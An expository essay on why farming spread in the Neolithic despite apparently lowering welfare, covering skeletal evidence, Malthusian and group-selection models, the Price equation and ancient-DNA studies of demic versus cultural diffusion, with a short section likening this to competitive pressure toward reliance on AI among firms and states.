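# Selection among groups for technologies that raise numbers but not welfare: farming and AI

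## What would it mean for competition between groups to select a technology?

The Neolithic transition is the change from foraging (hunting, fishing and gathering) to farming. It began about 11,500 years ago in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, and happened independently in several other regions. In *Genes, Culture, and Agriculture*, O'Brien and Laland (2012) report that counts of separate centres of plant domestication range from seven to ten. Farming now feeds nearly everyone, yet many early farmers seem to have been shorter, sicker and harder worked than the foragers before them. O'Brien and Laland list heavy labour, frequent failure and ill health among farming's unintended by-products, and add that in some cases it offered no clear economic incentive.

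One explanation for the spread of farming is that groups that farmed grew, held land and displaced or absorbed their neighbours, taking the practice with them. Farming could spread this way without making anyone better off. If so, other technologies might spread the same way, but people who use this idea often mean different things by it.

### Dates and numbers

Where people domesticated their own crops, the shift to farming was slow. Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*, describe foragers in the Levant who gathered and ground wild grain and built in stone for thousands of years before anyone lived mainly from crops. Hunting and gathering still mattered there 9,000 years ago. In China people domesticated millet between 10,300 and 8,700 years ago and rice between 6,900 and 6,600 years ago, but took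 millennia to become dependent on cereals. Elsewhere farming arrived from outside. It reached the Nile valley about 7,500 years ago, more or less as a complete package, and southern Europe between 8,000 and 7,500 years ago. In the Baltic lands, broad-scale farming began only about 4,000 years ago.

Farming's clearest advantage was that it could feed more people on the same land. Isern, Fort and de Rioja (2017), in *The ancient cline of haplogroup K*, modelled the spread of farming across Europe on a map where each cell could hold 3,200 farmers or 160 foragers. They took that twenty-to-one ratio from ethnographic records, and it is best treated as approximate because forager population densities vary enormously. *Modern Humans Did Not Admix with Neanderthals during Their Range Expansion*, a paper on a much earlier migration, gives a range of 0.01 to 0.35 people per square kilometre for actual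 forager groups.

The same paper cites estimates of 5 to 10 million people in the world before farming. By 2,000 years ago there were more than 200 million, according to the economist John Gowdy in *The Ultrasocial Origin of Our Existential Crisis*, the opening chapter of his book *Ultrasocial*. This twenty- to fortyfold rise took some 9,500 years, so the population grew by an average of only 0.03 to 0.04 per cent a year.

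Births seem to have risen much faster than that. In *When the world's population took off*, Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel interprets an abrupt increase in the share of young skeletons in cemeteries as a sign of higher fertility, and estimates about two more births per woman. If all those additional children had lived to have children themselves, the population would have roughly doubled every generation. Over the long run it grew far more slowly, so deaths must have risen nearly as much as births.

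### How much worse did early farmers live?

The skeletal evidence of worse health is strong in some regions and weaker in others, and specialists dispute how to read it. Scholars once thought the population boom happened because farmers were healthier. Studies of skeletons overturned that view, notably those in the 1984 collection *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, as Mummert, Esche and colleagues (2011) recount in *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition*. Much of the evidence concerns height, because children who go hungry or are often ill tend to grow less. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review with 14 analyses of falling stature from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, and mentions regions where stature held steady or rose. Central and southeastern Europe has one of the better records. Macintosh, Pinhasi and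 Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, compared 407 adult skeletons from there and describe stunted growth among early farmers, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery. For South Asia, *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports a drop in stature of 1.2 standard units between the Mesolithic foragers, the last before farming, and all later populations.

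Farmers might have been shorter because their ancestors were shorter, especially in Europe, where the farmers were largely newcomers. Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tested this using both bones and DNA from 167 prehistoric Europeans. Compared with people from before farming, Neolithic individuals fell 3.82 cm short of the height predicted from their genes. When the researchers also adjusted for overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and a gap of that size would occur by chance about one time in eight. They think the adjustment counts some of the genetic effect twice, which is fair, but only 23 of the skeletons came from before farming, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

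Stock and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. They measured 3,507 skeletons from seven regions and found that in most regions bodies had begun to shrink before farming. In China stature stayed much the same through the transition to farming. In the Levant men's stature fell between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago, starting long before anyone farmed, and then levelled off. People in both places domesticated their own plants over millennia. The harm may have been worst for people who took up farming quickly, or who carried crops into climates that did not suit them.

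The osteological paradox also makes skeletal evidence hard to interpret. McFadden, Anderson and colleagues (2026) review it in *From Optimism to Opportunity*, more than thirty years after it was first stated. Disease takes time to mark bone, so someone who dies within days of falling ill leaves an unmarked skeleton, while someone who survives for years may leave a scarred one. A healthier population can therefore leave sicker-looking remains. Stature is ambiguous too. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, which covers the central Mediterranean, raises the possibility that early farmers' bodies diverted energy from growth to reproduction as births came closer together. Much of the evidence that farming meant harder work comes from living peoples. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human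 musculoskeletal health* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less sedentary leisure, and that children in farming societies generally start work earlier. It also stresses that activity varies widely within each way of life. Together, this evidence suggests that early farming made life worse for many people in several regions, but nobody has shown that it did so everywhere.

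### Welfare, fitness and group size

The puzzle only looks like a contradiction if one treats three quantities as the same thing.

Welfare is how well individual people live: their health, food, leisure, safety and autonomy. An individual's fitness is their success in leaving surviving offspring. Suppose a forager mother bears four children and two grow up, while a farming mother bears six and on average 2.2 grow up. The farmer has spent more of her life pregnant and lost nearly twice as many children, but she has left ten per cent more surviving children. If that difference continued for ten generations, her line would be about two and a half times the size of the forager's.

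A group's size depends on more than how many children its members have. A village can grow by taking captives, attracting spouses or absorbing a hungry band from the next valley, without any founding family having more children than before. It can also stay small despite high fertility if its grown children all move away. Gowdy writes that as farming spread, the Darwinian fitness of human groups rose while the well-being of most individuals fell, and he takes population growth as the evidence of fitness. That is reasonable for the world as a whole, but we can't tell from a single village's growth alone whether it came from births or newcomers.

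There are several ways to explain why farming spread. People may have chosen it because they expected to live better. They may have been right at first, which would be consistent with the stable physical condition of people in the Chinese record, or they may have been mistaken. Alternatively, farmers may have left more surviving children, who learned to farm from their parents, so that the share of farmers rose even if no forager took up farming. Or farming groups may have replaced other groups by taking their land, breaking them up or absorbing them, which is roughly what Gowdy and his fellow economist Lisi Krall mean when they say that selection among groups drove the transition.

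All of these could have operated at once. The spread of farming is consistent with any of them, but they differ in what would have stopped it. If people farmed for the benefits, farming should have stalled wherever they could see that it made them worse off and were free to return to foraging. If it spread because farmers raised more children, it would have kept spreading even if every forager rejected it. If groups replaced groups, foragers who raised as many children as the farmers could still have lost their land to a larger or better organised village.

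### Group selection and its kinds

In group selection, a trait spreads because groups that have it outgrow, outlast or replace groups that lack it. For example, some birds in a flock might give alarm calls when a hawk appears. If flocks with callers lose fewer birds and last longer, calling can become common even though it puts the caller at risk.

In that example the trait passes down through genes. Cultural group selection is the same process acting on practices and institutions that people learn. For example, one village might require every household to put a tenth of its grain into a common store, while the next village has no such rule. After two bad harvests, the village without a store breaks up and its neighbour farms the empty fields. This can happen without any genetic difference between the villages, as long as their customs differ, the differences last, and they affect which villages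 survive. Conformity and the punishment of rule-breakers help the differences last, since newcomers who have to follow local custom don't dilute it.

Many theorists use the term more broadly, to include cases where people copy a more successful group or move into one. But a band that looks at its neighbours and decides to plant barley has made a choice, so a theory that counts this as group selection partly merges group selection with the explanation from benefits. The narrower sense, in which groups grow or disappear, keeps the two explanations separate.

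Success for a group is also ambiguous. Biologists distinguish two senses of multilevel selection, or selection at more than one level, called MLS1 and MLS2. MLS1 measures a group's success by the number of offspring its members have. If a hundred people in a farming village raise 120 children to adulthood and a hundred people in a forager band raise 100, the village has done better, even if it never founds another village. MLS2 measures a group's success by the number of new groups it founds. If the village sends out settlers who start two more villages while the band never divides, the village has two offspring and the band has none. The two measures can give different results, since a custom that made villages quarrel and split early would succeed under MLS2 by producing many small villages, but perhaps not under MLS1, because the number of people might not increase.

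Charles Darwin described a version of this idea in *The Descent of Man* (1871), reproduced online by Classics in the History of Psychology. He imagines a man in a tribe who invents a new snare or weapon. The others imitate him out of self-interest, and everyone gains. If the invention were important enough, Darwin writes, "the tribe would increase in number, spread, and supplant other tribes". Individual choice within the tribe and replacement between tribes both favor the invention in this example, because it raises welfare, fitness and group size together. Farming is a harder case because it may have lowered welfare while raising the other two.

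### From villages to firms and states

Writers on AI first compared it to the Neolithic because of the scale of the change. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI ends up replacing human labour in most domains, the closest analogues in world history would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. This comparison doesn't imply that anyone would be better or worse off. Guive Assadi is interested in the mechanism, and calls a future that competition produces and that almost no one would have chosen an "evolutionary future". Allan Dafoe has made a related argument about rivalry among states. The worry is that reliance on AI could spread as farming did. Reliance here means handing work and decisions to AI systems to the point where it would be hard to do without them. If firms or states that rely on AI outgrow the ones that hold back, reliance would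 become common whether or not it was good for the people inside them.

The terms need adjusting when the groups are firms. A firm's size is its revenue, capital or market share, and headcount is a poor measure of any of these. A Neolithic village could grow only by adding people, whereas a firm can double its sales while dismissing half its staff. It is also less clear who a firm's members are. In a small village, the people who worked the fields were more or less the people who ate the harvest. A firm has workers, owners and customers, and a technology that hurts the workers may benefit the other two. Workers' children also don't inherit their parents' employer, so individual fitness no longer applies, and neither does MLS1. Selection among firms then consists of some firms growing faster than others, founding offshoots, buying rivals or going bankrupt, and of other firms copying the successful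 ones.

A state's members are easier to identify, since they are its citizens, but its size is harder to define. Size might mean population, territory, economic output or military strength, and a state can gain in one while it loses in another. There are only about two hundred states, and they rarely found new ones, so there is little scope for selection by outright replacement. Selection would have to happen mostly through unequal growth and copying.

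The survival of farming societies offers only limited reassurance about AI. A farming village depended on its members to work and raise children, so there was a limit to how badly they could live before the village began to shrink. Firms and states have so far depended on people too, for labour if not for children. To the extent that AI systems take over that labour, a group could keep growing while its members lived worse than that limit once allowed.

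## How can a way of life spread while its members live worse?

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, gave part of the answer in 1798 when he argued that population tends to grow until food runs short. In his view, better harvests lead to more people but don't leave them better fed in the long run. Economists call an economy Malthusian if its population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which the population holds steady.

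### More people on the same land

The argument's two assumptions are that people with more food raise more surviving children and that each extra worker on the same land adds less to the harvest than the one before.

Suppose 100 people live in a valley, and births match deaths when each person has one basket of grain a day. A better crop then doubles the harvest. Everyone has two baskets, more children survive, and the population grows. But the valley stays the same size, so 400 people might harvest only twice as much as 100 people would with the same crop. At that point each person is back to one basket, and growth stops with four times as many people in the valley as before.

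The people who lived through the growth did gain. Someone who planted the new crop in the first year was right to think that she and her children would eat better, and the crowding came only later.

This mechanism returns income per head to its old level but no lower. For welfare to fall below that level, something else has to get worse. The simplest case is longer work. If farming takes eight hours to produce the food that five hours of foraging used to provide, people have the same diet and three hours less leisure. Disease is more complicated because it raises deaths at any given diet, so the population stops growing sooner and the survivors have more food each. The economist Lemin Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, notes that disease and war both raise living standards in the standard theory, which is why the economic historian Gregory Clark could call violence and bad sanitation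 "friends of mankind" before 1800. A crowded village might therefore be better fed than a forager band but much sicker, and its members are worse off overall only if the illness outweighs the extra food.

All this explains how one valley could become fuller and more miserable, but not why the valleys around it would go the same way.

### A model of farmers and foragers

Let p be the share of people in a region who farm. If the number of farmers grows faster than the number of foragers by s a year, the farmers' share rises at a rate of sp(1 − p). Some foragers may also copy farmers they meet. They meet more of them when p is high, so copying at a rate a adds ap(1 − p). Finally, some farmers may give up farming, at a rate m, which takes away mp. Together these give:

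dp/dt = (s + a)p(1 − p) − mp

Suppose, for illustration, that the farming population's annual growth rate is 0.45 percentage points higher than the foragers', and that no foragers take up farming and no farmers give it up. Farmers would take about 976 years to go from 10 per cent of the population to 90 per cent, because the ratio of farmers to foragers would have to rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1. Someone who lived for sixty years at the start would have seen the farmers' share rise from 10 per cent to just under 13.

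Now suppose that a forager's welfare is 1 and a farmer's is 0.8. Over those 976 years average welfare falls from 0.98 to 0.82, even though every farmer and forager lives as their parents did. The average falls only because farmers, who are worse off, leave more descendants.

Welfare doesn't appear in the equation. It can affect the outcome only by changing what people do, for example if miserable farmers go back to foraging. If 0.1 per cent of farmers go back each year and there is no copying, farmers settle at 78 per cent of the population, where the number leaving balances their faster growth. If more than about one farmer in 220 (0.45 per cent) goes back each year, farming dies out, even if everyone farms at the start. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how easily people could go back.

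The speed in the equation also depends only on the sum of s and a, so it is hard to work out from dates alone how farming spread. The curve is the same whether farmers have more children or foragers copy them at the same rate. Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, discusses a related confusion in theories of cultural group selection. A practice can spread because the people who have it leave more offspring or because it attracts more imitators, and he wants modellers to do more work on the first route.

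The least realistic assumption is that the growth advantage stays constant for a thousand years. In a Malthusian economy, farmers stop multiplying once their land is full. Suppose they start with a tenth of the people and a tenth of the land. Suppose also that farming supports twenty times as many people as foraging on the same area, the ratio that Isern and colleagues used for Europe. If foragers' numbers hold steady, farmers growing at 0.45 per cent a year fill their land in about 670 years. They then make up 69 per cent of the population, and their share stops rising unless they take more land or foragers copy them.

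*Natural Selection and Neanderthal Extinction in a Malthusian Economy* (Chu 2022) models this kind of contest for land between rival groups of hunter-gatherers. A larger group occupies more land, so one group's growth makes the other shrink. If doubling a group's size relative to its rival less than doubles its land relative to the rival's, each member of the larger group has less land, the group's growth slows, and both groups survive. If land rises in proportion to numbers, one group can drive the other to extinction just by needing fewer resources to raise each child or by wanting more children, even if the losing group is no worse at finding food.

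### Adding groups to the model

So far the model has counted individuals and ignored the groups they live in. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, brings groups in. It splits the change in a trait's average frequency into a part that comes from differences between groups and a part that comes from changes inside them. For groups that start at the same size, one can write it as:

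change in average p = Cov(w, p)/w̄ + E(wΔp)/w̄

Here p is the share of farmers in a group, w is the group's new size divided by its old size, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance term, Cov, is positive when groups with a larger share of farmers tend to grow more. The E term is an average across groups, with more weight on those that grow more, and it measures the effect of people taking up or giving up farming within their own group.

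For example, take two villages of 100 people. In one, 80 per cent of people farm, and in the other 20 per cent do. Over a generation the first grows to 120 people while the second stays at 100. That alone would raise the overall share of farmers from 50 per cent to 52.7. But farming is hard work, and in each village the share of farmers drops by 2 points as some people give it up. The overall share rises by only 0.7 points. If the drop within each village were 3 points, the overall share would fall even though the village with more farmers grew faster.

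Mixing greatly weakens selection between villages. Suppose people move between the villages until farmers make up 65 per cent of one and 35 per cent of the other. The difference in shares is now half what it was, and if growth depends on the share of farmers, so is the difference in growth rates. The between-group part therefore falls to a quarter of its old size, about 0.7 points, and the 2-point loss within villages outweighs it.

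The Price equation is an accounting method and can't explain why a village grew. The farming village's numbers would be the same if each farmer had more surviving children and the village did nothing as a group. Richerson and his co-authors (2003) follow Price in using "group selection" for selection on heritable variation at any level above the individual. Under this broad definition, a result like the one in the example can count as group selection whether or not the groups compete as groups.

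### What cultural group selection requires

Groups must differ in some lasting custom that affects how well they do, as the villages differed in whether they stored grain. Children and newcomers have to learn the custom faithfully, or a successful group will lose it before its success matters. And people must not move between groups so freely, or bring so many of their old habits, that the groups become alike.

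Customs meet these conditions more easily than genes do. A woman who marries into another village brings her genes with her, but she may follow her new neighbours' customs. However, *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes a "cancellation effect" at the level of groups. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and both sides inherited the same helpful custom from one parent group, the custom gives neither an advantage. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, argue that the mechanisms that allow cultural group selection are of the same kind as those that make cultures branch like a family tree. Researchers are therefore more likely to find such selection in a region where customs follow lines of descent than in one where neighbours have swapped customs freely.

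If the conditions hold, a custom can spread by three main routes. Groups that have it may destroy or conquer groups that don't. They may grow faster and found new groups. Or members of other groups may see that they are successful and imitate them. The route depends partly on how easy the custom is to see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of gangs of lobster fishers. Neighbouring gangs can see a radio antenna on a boat and copy it. Bookkeeping is hidden from them, but a good system could still spread without being copied if gangs without one tend to go out of business. Farming is easy to see, like the antenna, so if foragers near farmers didn't take it up, ignorance of it was probably not the reason.

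### How fast does extinction work?

The best-known attempt to measure spread through group extinction uses anthropologists' records of wars between small groups in New Guinea. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used these records in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* to ask whether groups die out often enough for selection between them to matter. One of their strongest cases was the Mae Enga, a highland people. According to Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, about 35 per cent of Mae Enga men died from causes related to war, and 18 per cent of clans went extinct in each generation of 25 years. According to Wu, the extinction rate comes from a count of fourteen groups, five of which disappeared over 50 years and were replaced by new groups that split off from the survivors.

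Even at this rate, change is slow. Suppose clans without some custom go extinct at 18 per cent a generation, clans with it never do, and the surviving clans fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The custom would take about 550 years to spread from 10 per cent of clans to 90 per cent. If it only halved the risk of extinction, to 9 per cent, it would take about 1,050 years. That is close to the 976 years in the farming example, so constant warfare could produce an s of roughly 0.45 per cent a year if farming halved a group's chance of destruction.

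Few customs protect people that well, and most peoples have probably fought less than the Mae Enga, so selection by extinction will usually be slower than this. It is too slow to explain a custom that spreads across a region within a century or two, but it may be fast enough for farming, which generally took much longer. However, the Mae Enga and their rivals all grew crops, so their wars show how fast groups can replace one another but aren't evidence that farmers replaced foragers in this way.

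### Copying is faster, but what do people copy?

Imitation can work much faster, because no group has to die. Boyd and Richerson (2002), in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, start from a standard model in which people imitate those who do better than themselves, then divide the population into groups whose members can also observe people in neighboring groups. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, recounts their example of norms about drinking. Drinking harms people in the long run, but some drink anyway because they care much less about the future than the present.

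Either of two norms can be stable once most people in a group follow it, so a group may be stuck with the worse one. People near the border notice that their neighbours are doing better and begin to copy them. Once enough have switched, local pressure favours the new norm, and people in the next group can start to notice. A helpful norm can spread this way from a single group to all the others. Groups can also combine good norms that arose in different places, which is harder if a conqueror replaces everything at once.

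Collins asks whether this is group selection, since a norm that spreads inside a new group presumably benefits the individuals who adopt it there. It isn't group selection in the narrower sense of the term.

If people copy neighbours who live better, and farmers live worse, copying should spread foraging. In the equation above, a would be negative, and at −0.45 per cent a year it would cancel the farmers' growth advantage. Copying would help farming only if people judged success by something other than welfare, such as the size of a village or the grain in its stores. Then, with a copying rate of 2 per cent a year on top of the same growth advantage, farming would go from 10 to 90 per cent in about 180 years.

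People may also copy a way of life without judging its success. *Designing cultural multilevel selection research for sustainability science* compares socially learned cultural traits to viruses, because they can pass from person to person regardless of how they affect their carriers' well-being. This is a weak explanation for farming, which takes much more effort to adopt than a song or a rumour. A new farmer has to clear land and wait months for a harvest, and has plenty of time to notice whether it is worth the trouble.

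### Wu: selection for bread over flowers

Economists who have modelled competition between societies disagree about what it favours. Wu argues that it favours whatever feeds more people. He divides goods into "subsistence", such as bread, and "luxury", such as flowers. Both make people happier, but bread does more for population growth. The distinction is relative, so beef is a luxury compared with potatoes but subsistence compared with diamonds.

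In his model, as in the valley, population growth fixes how much bread each person has in the long run, but it doesn't fix the number of flowers. Living standards therefore settle at a level proportional to (B/A)^β, where A is productivity in subsistence goods, B is productivity in luxuries, and β is how much people value luxuries. An invention that produces more flowers makes people permanently better off, while one that produces more bread makes them permanently worse off, because the extra people it feeds have to share the flowers.

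Suppose that β is one half and that farming raises productivity in subsistence goods by 56 per cent and changes nothing else. If output rises with the square root of the number of workers, as it does in the valley, the population grows to about 2.4 times its old size. Each person then has as much bread as before but 36 per cent fewer luxuries, and living standards fall to 0.8 of their old level. Farmers could therefore be this much worse off than foragers without any new disease or longer hours, because farming raised productivity only in food.

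Some of Wu's evidence for the division is good. In England in the three centuries before 1800, barley and oats, the cheap grains that poor people ate, accounted for almost all of the effect of wages on births and deaths, though they made up only about a tenth of the economy. Wu also cites estimates that potatoes were responsible for about a quarter of the Old World's population growth between 1700 and 1900, and maize for 18 per cent of China's between 1776 and 1910. The maize study found that the crop had no significant effect on economic growth.

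In the model, people should have grown steadily richer over thousands of years if luxury production improved even slightly faster than food production, but Wu thinks they didn't. He attributes this to "biased migration", in which people move from places with plenty of food to places with plenty of luxuries because life is better there. The migrants bring their own techniques and tastes, which dilute those of their hosts. Migration therefore spreads techniques for producing food, but not those for producing luxuries, because the people who have them don't want to leave.

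Wu tests this in a simulated world of 100 regions where luxury techniques improve twice as fast as subsistence techniques. Without migration, average living standards rise about tenfold in ten thousand years. The upward trend disappears when migrants carry techniques between regions, even if only one person in a thousand moves each year when a neighbouring region is twice as rich. In another version, where people adopt a migrant's technique only if it is better than their own, living standards rise for a long time before levelling off.

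The historical evidence for biased migration is less convincing. Between 1600 and 1650 the cities of northern Europe grew by 0.32 per cent a year although deaths there exceeded births by 0.33 per cent, so migrants from the countryside must have made up the difference. This fits Wu's model, but cities were also unhealthy and offered work, which would explain the same figures. Wu has no comparable data for the Neolithic.

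Wu explains the spread of farming through both individual choice and conquest. Whatever others do, each person does best by farming, even though everyone would be better off if nobody farmed. A group that foresaw this and agreed to keep foraging would avoid the problem for a time. But its farming neighbours would be poorer, more numerous and in need of land, so they would invade. This argument depends on the assumption that being poor and numerous makes a society more dangerous.

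### Levine and Modica: selection for surplus

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Anti-Malthus*, argue the opposite. They doubt that farmers on the edge of starvation, who can't spare an hour from the fields, could defend themselves against well-fed neighbours with weapons. In their model, conflict between societies rewards "free resources", which are what a society has left after feeding its people, paying them enough to keep working, and meeting other claims such as the demands of its elites. The society must also spend this surplus on power, so one that makes jewellery with it will lose to one that makes swords, even though people would rather have the jewellery.

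This changes the result considerably in the valley from the start of this section. Suppose its people have the better crop and each still needs one basket to survive.

| People in the valley | Baskets produced | Baskets per head | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 4 | 75 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 100 |
| 400 | 400 | 1 | 0 |

Malthus would expect the valley to fill up to 400 people, who would have nothing to spare for war. The 25 people live best, but there are too few of them. The valley with 100 people has the largest surplus, so conflict favours it, and its members have twice what they need to survive. To stay at that size, they need customs that limit births, such as a rule that couples can't marry until they own property.

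Levine and Modica model a world of many plots of land, each with its own customs. They assume that a society with more total power is better able to disrupt its neighbours and resist disruption. They prove that over the long run the world spends most of its time under the strongest society that meets two conditions. Its people must have reasons of their own to keep up its customs, since an arrangement that individuals want to break won't last however strong it makes the group. It must also try to expand, because a society that never recovers lost territory gradually shrinks. Even the strongest society can fall through bad luck. The result also assumes that a single number can capture everything that makes a society powerful, which is a strong simplification.

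In this model, farming can still make people worse off. Suppose each of 10 foragers produces three baskets and needs one, which leaves a surplus of 20. Farming might support 200 people on the same land, each producing two baskets, for a surplus of 200. The farmers are poorer but can easily overwhelm the foragers. Levine and Modica use this reasoning to explain a simulation by the economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi, in which farming lowers welfare and spreads by conquest. But a better technology can lower income per head, raise it, or first lower it and then raise it, depending on how quickly the returns to extra workers diminish. In Levine and Modica's account, the Industrial Revolution raised both population and income.

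### Which model fits better?

Wu calls Levine and Modica's model a special case of his own, in which the resources that rulers control serve as subsistence. That understates their disagreement, because in his history poor societies repeatedly overrun rich ones. Song China had an income per head of about $1,500 in 1990 dollars in the eleventh century, very high for its time, but it lost its northern half to the Jurchens and then the rest to the Mongols. These defeats are awkward for Levine and Modica, who reply in general terms that "barbarian hordes" are often the destroyers but rarely build lasting institutions. They are also awkward for Wu, because the Jurchens and Mongols were far less numerous than the Chinese and so didn't win by feeding more people.

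The kingdom of Qin fits both models. In the fourth century BC its minister Shang Yang punished commerce, rewarded farming and restricted entertainment. Qin went on to conquer all six of its rivals, but its people were poor and gained little from its success. Wu sees Qin as a society that gave up luxury for subsistence, though Levine and Modica could equally see it as one that chose swords over jewellery.

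They also disagree about migration. Levine and Modica cite a model by the economist Jeffrey Ely in which good institutions spread because people move freely to better-run places, though they doubt that institutions usually spread this way. In Wu's model people also move towards better lives, but they make the places they move to worse. The difference comes mostly from what migrants do when they arrive. Migration spreads ways of life that make people better off if migrants adopt their hosts' way of life, but if they bring their own and it takes over, migration spreads whichever way of life produces the most migrants.

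For early farming, the disagreement is about how much surplus the farmers had. If they outnumbered foragers by twenty to one on the same area of land, each farmer would need only a twentieth of a forager's surplus to match the foragers' total. Even quite poor farmers could have produced that much, though they would also have had to organise themselves to use it. Farmers who ate everything they grew would have had no surplus, and on Levine and Modica's account they would have been easy to defeat. Evidence of stored grain and organised fighting where farming was spreading would therefore support their model, while evidence of hungry villages that kept expanding would support Wu's.

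## Did farming spread through farmers' children or through foragers' copying?

Farming could have spread because farmers outgrew foragers and moved into new regions, which archaeologists call demic diffusion, or because foragers copied their neighbours, which they call cultural diffusion. In the equation for farmers and foragers, these processes correspond to the growth advantage s and the copying rate a. If farming spread mainly by demic diffusion, the people farming a region a thousand years later should descend mostly from farmers who came from elsewhere, whereas under cultural diffusion they should descend mostly from local foragers. Ancient DNA can distinguish the two, at least in Europe, but dates alone can't.

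### The wave of advance

In 1971 Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza made the first quantitative estimate of how fast farming spread across Europe. They plotted radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites against distance from possible starting points in the Near East, and found an average speed of about 1 km a year. Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman (2005) repeated the analysis with 735 sites in *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* and found a speed of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. At that pace farming took more than 3,000 years, or about a hundred generations, to reach the north-west of the continent.

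Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the steady speed with a model from population biology, the wave of advance. Suppose that farmers multiply wherever land is free, and that their grown children settle a short way off in any direction. Where the land is already full, these moves have little effect. At the edge of the farmed area, though, some of the settlers reach land with hardly any farmers on it, multiply there, and later send their own children further on. Once the wave is well away from its starting point, its edge moves at a constant speed:

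speed = 2√(growth rate × mobility)

The growth rate is how fast farmers multiply while land is plentiful. Mobility measures how quickly people spread out. Davison, Dolukhanov and colleagues, in *Environmental effects on the spread of the Neolithic*, define it as the square of the distance people move, divided by four times the interval between moves. If everyone moves 30 km in a random direction once every 15 years, mobility is 900/60, or 15 square kilometres a year. Baggaley, Boys and colleagues (2012), in *Inference for population dynamics in the Neolithic period*, use that value with a growth rate of 2 per cent a year. The product is 0.3 and its square root is about 0.55. The edge moves at twice that, or about 1.1 km a year.

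The number of people the land can support doesn't appear in the formula. If farming feeds twenty times as many people as foraging, that determines how crowded the land becomes behind the advancing edge, but the speed of the advance depends on how fast farmers multiply while there are still few of them.

Speed rises with the square root of mobility, so farmers would have to be sixteen times as mobile to advance four times as fast. That makes it hard to explain why they did advance that fast in some places. Davison and colleagues cite speeds of 4 to 6 km a year along the Danube and Rhine and about 10 km a year on the Mediterranean coast. They suggest that people preferred to travel along rivers and coasts, but even then some would have had to move more than 250 km in 15 years. Farming may therefore have advanced partly in leaps, with small groups passing over poor land to reach good soil further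 on.

Pinhasi and colleagues saw the average speed of farming's spread as evidence for demic diffusion. They took population growth rates of 2.9 to 3.5 per cent a year and typical distances moved from anthropological studies, allowed for the years that children spend with their parents, and predicted a speed of 0.6 to 1.1 km a year. They knew of no model of cultural diffusion that predicted the observed speed. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because copying would also begin next to existing farmers and spread outwards, and Davison and colleagues point out that almost the same equations describe both processes. Later models that combined the two fitted the observed speed with copying responsible for between zero and about 40 per cent of it.

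### Whose descendants were the farmers?

Geneticists first tried to answer this with DNA from living people. Pinhasi and colleagues list estimates that Near Eastern farmers contributed from about 20 to 65 per cent of Europeans' ancestry. Two of the estimates, 22 per cent and 50 to 65 per cent, came from the same Y-chromosome data. DNA from skeletons is much better evidence, because researchers can compare early farmers directly with the foragers who lived in Europe before them.

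Ancient DNA shows that most of Europe's early farmers descended from people in Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, and around the Aegean Sea. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, cite earlier work that puts this ancestry above 75 per cent across Neolithic Europe. They also estimated it for 618 people who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. Farmer ancestry fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from where the expansion began. Four people, one from Spain and three from Germany, had less than 25 per cent farmer ancestry, and all four came from forager or mixed sites.

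LaPolice and colleagues simulated individual farmers and foragers in Europe to find out how much copying would produce this pattern. Each simulated person had parents, a location and a chromosome whose segments came from one population or the other. Every year people moved, and some had children or died. Foragers could also learn to farm, and were more likely to do so the larger the share of farmers around them, so the learning rate has the same role as *a* in the equation for farmers and foragers.

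The best fit was a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year. At the edge of the expansion, one farmer in a thousand converted one forager each year, so a village of 100 farmers would have converted one forager a decade. Copying at this rate made almost no difference to how fast farming spread. At higher rates the simulated ancestry changed long before the speed did:

| Foragers converted each year per 1,000 farmers at the edge | Farmers' ancestry once everyone farms | What drives the spread |
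|---|---|---|
| About 1 | High, as in the skeletons | Farmers' growth (copying accounts for 0.5 per cent of the speed) |
| More than 3 | Below half across most of the map | Mostly farmers' growth |
| More than 10 | Close to zero far from the origin | Mostly farmers' growth |
| More than 100 | Confined to the area near the origin | Mostly copying |

Ancestry is so sensitive to even a small intake of foragers because a forager who joins the farmers at the edge has children who farm and help settle the next stretch of land. Suppose farmers start a new settlement every 100 km, and each settlement takes 1 per cent of its people from local foragers. After thirty settlements, or 3,000 km, the original farmers' share of ancestry falls to 74 per cent. If each settlement takes in 5 per cent, it falls to 21 per cent.

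Farming could therefore have spread mainly through population growth even in a region full of foragers' descendants, because a few foragers who took up farming early could have multiplied and filled the region. LaPolice and colleagues warn against the common practice of treating unchanged ancestry as proof of copying. But the high share of Anatolian ancestry in Europe is hard to explain unless copying was rare.

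Marriage between farmers and foragers leaves much the same genetic trace as learning. If all the forager ancestry had come from mixed couples, those couples would have made up less than 3 per cent of matings. Each estimate assumes that the other route contributed nothing, so both are upper limits. They are also less precise than the published ranges suggest. On one map the range for the learning rate was 0.100 to 0.102 per cent a year, but different assumptions about age at death lowered the estimate to 0.071. Even so, every version that LaPolice and colleagues tried gave a rate close to 0.1 per cent.

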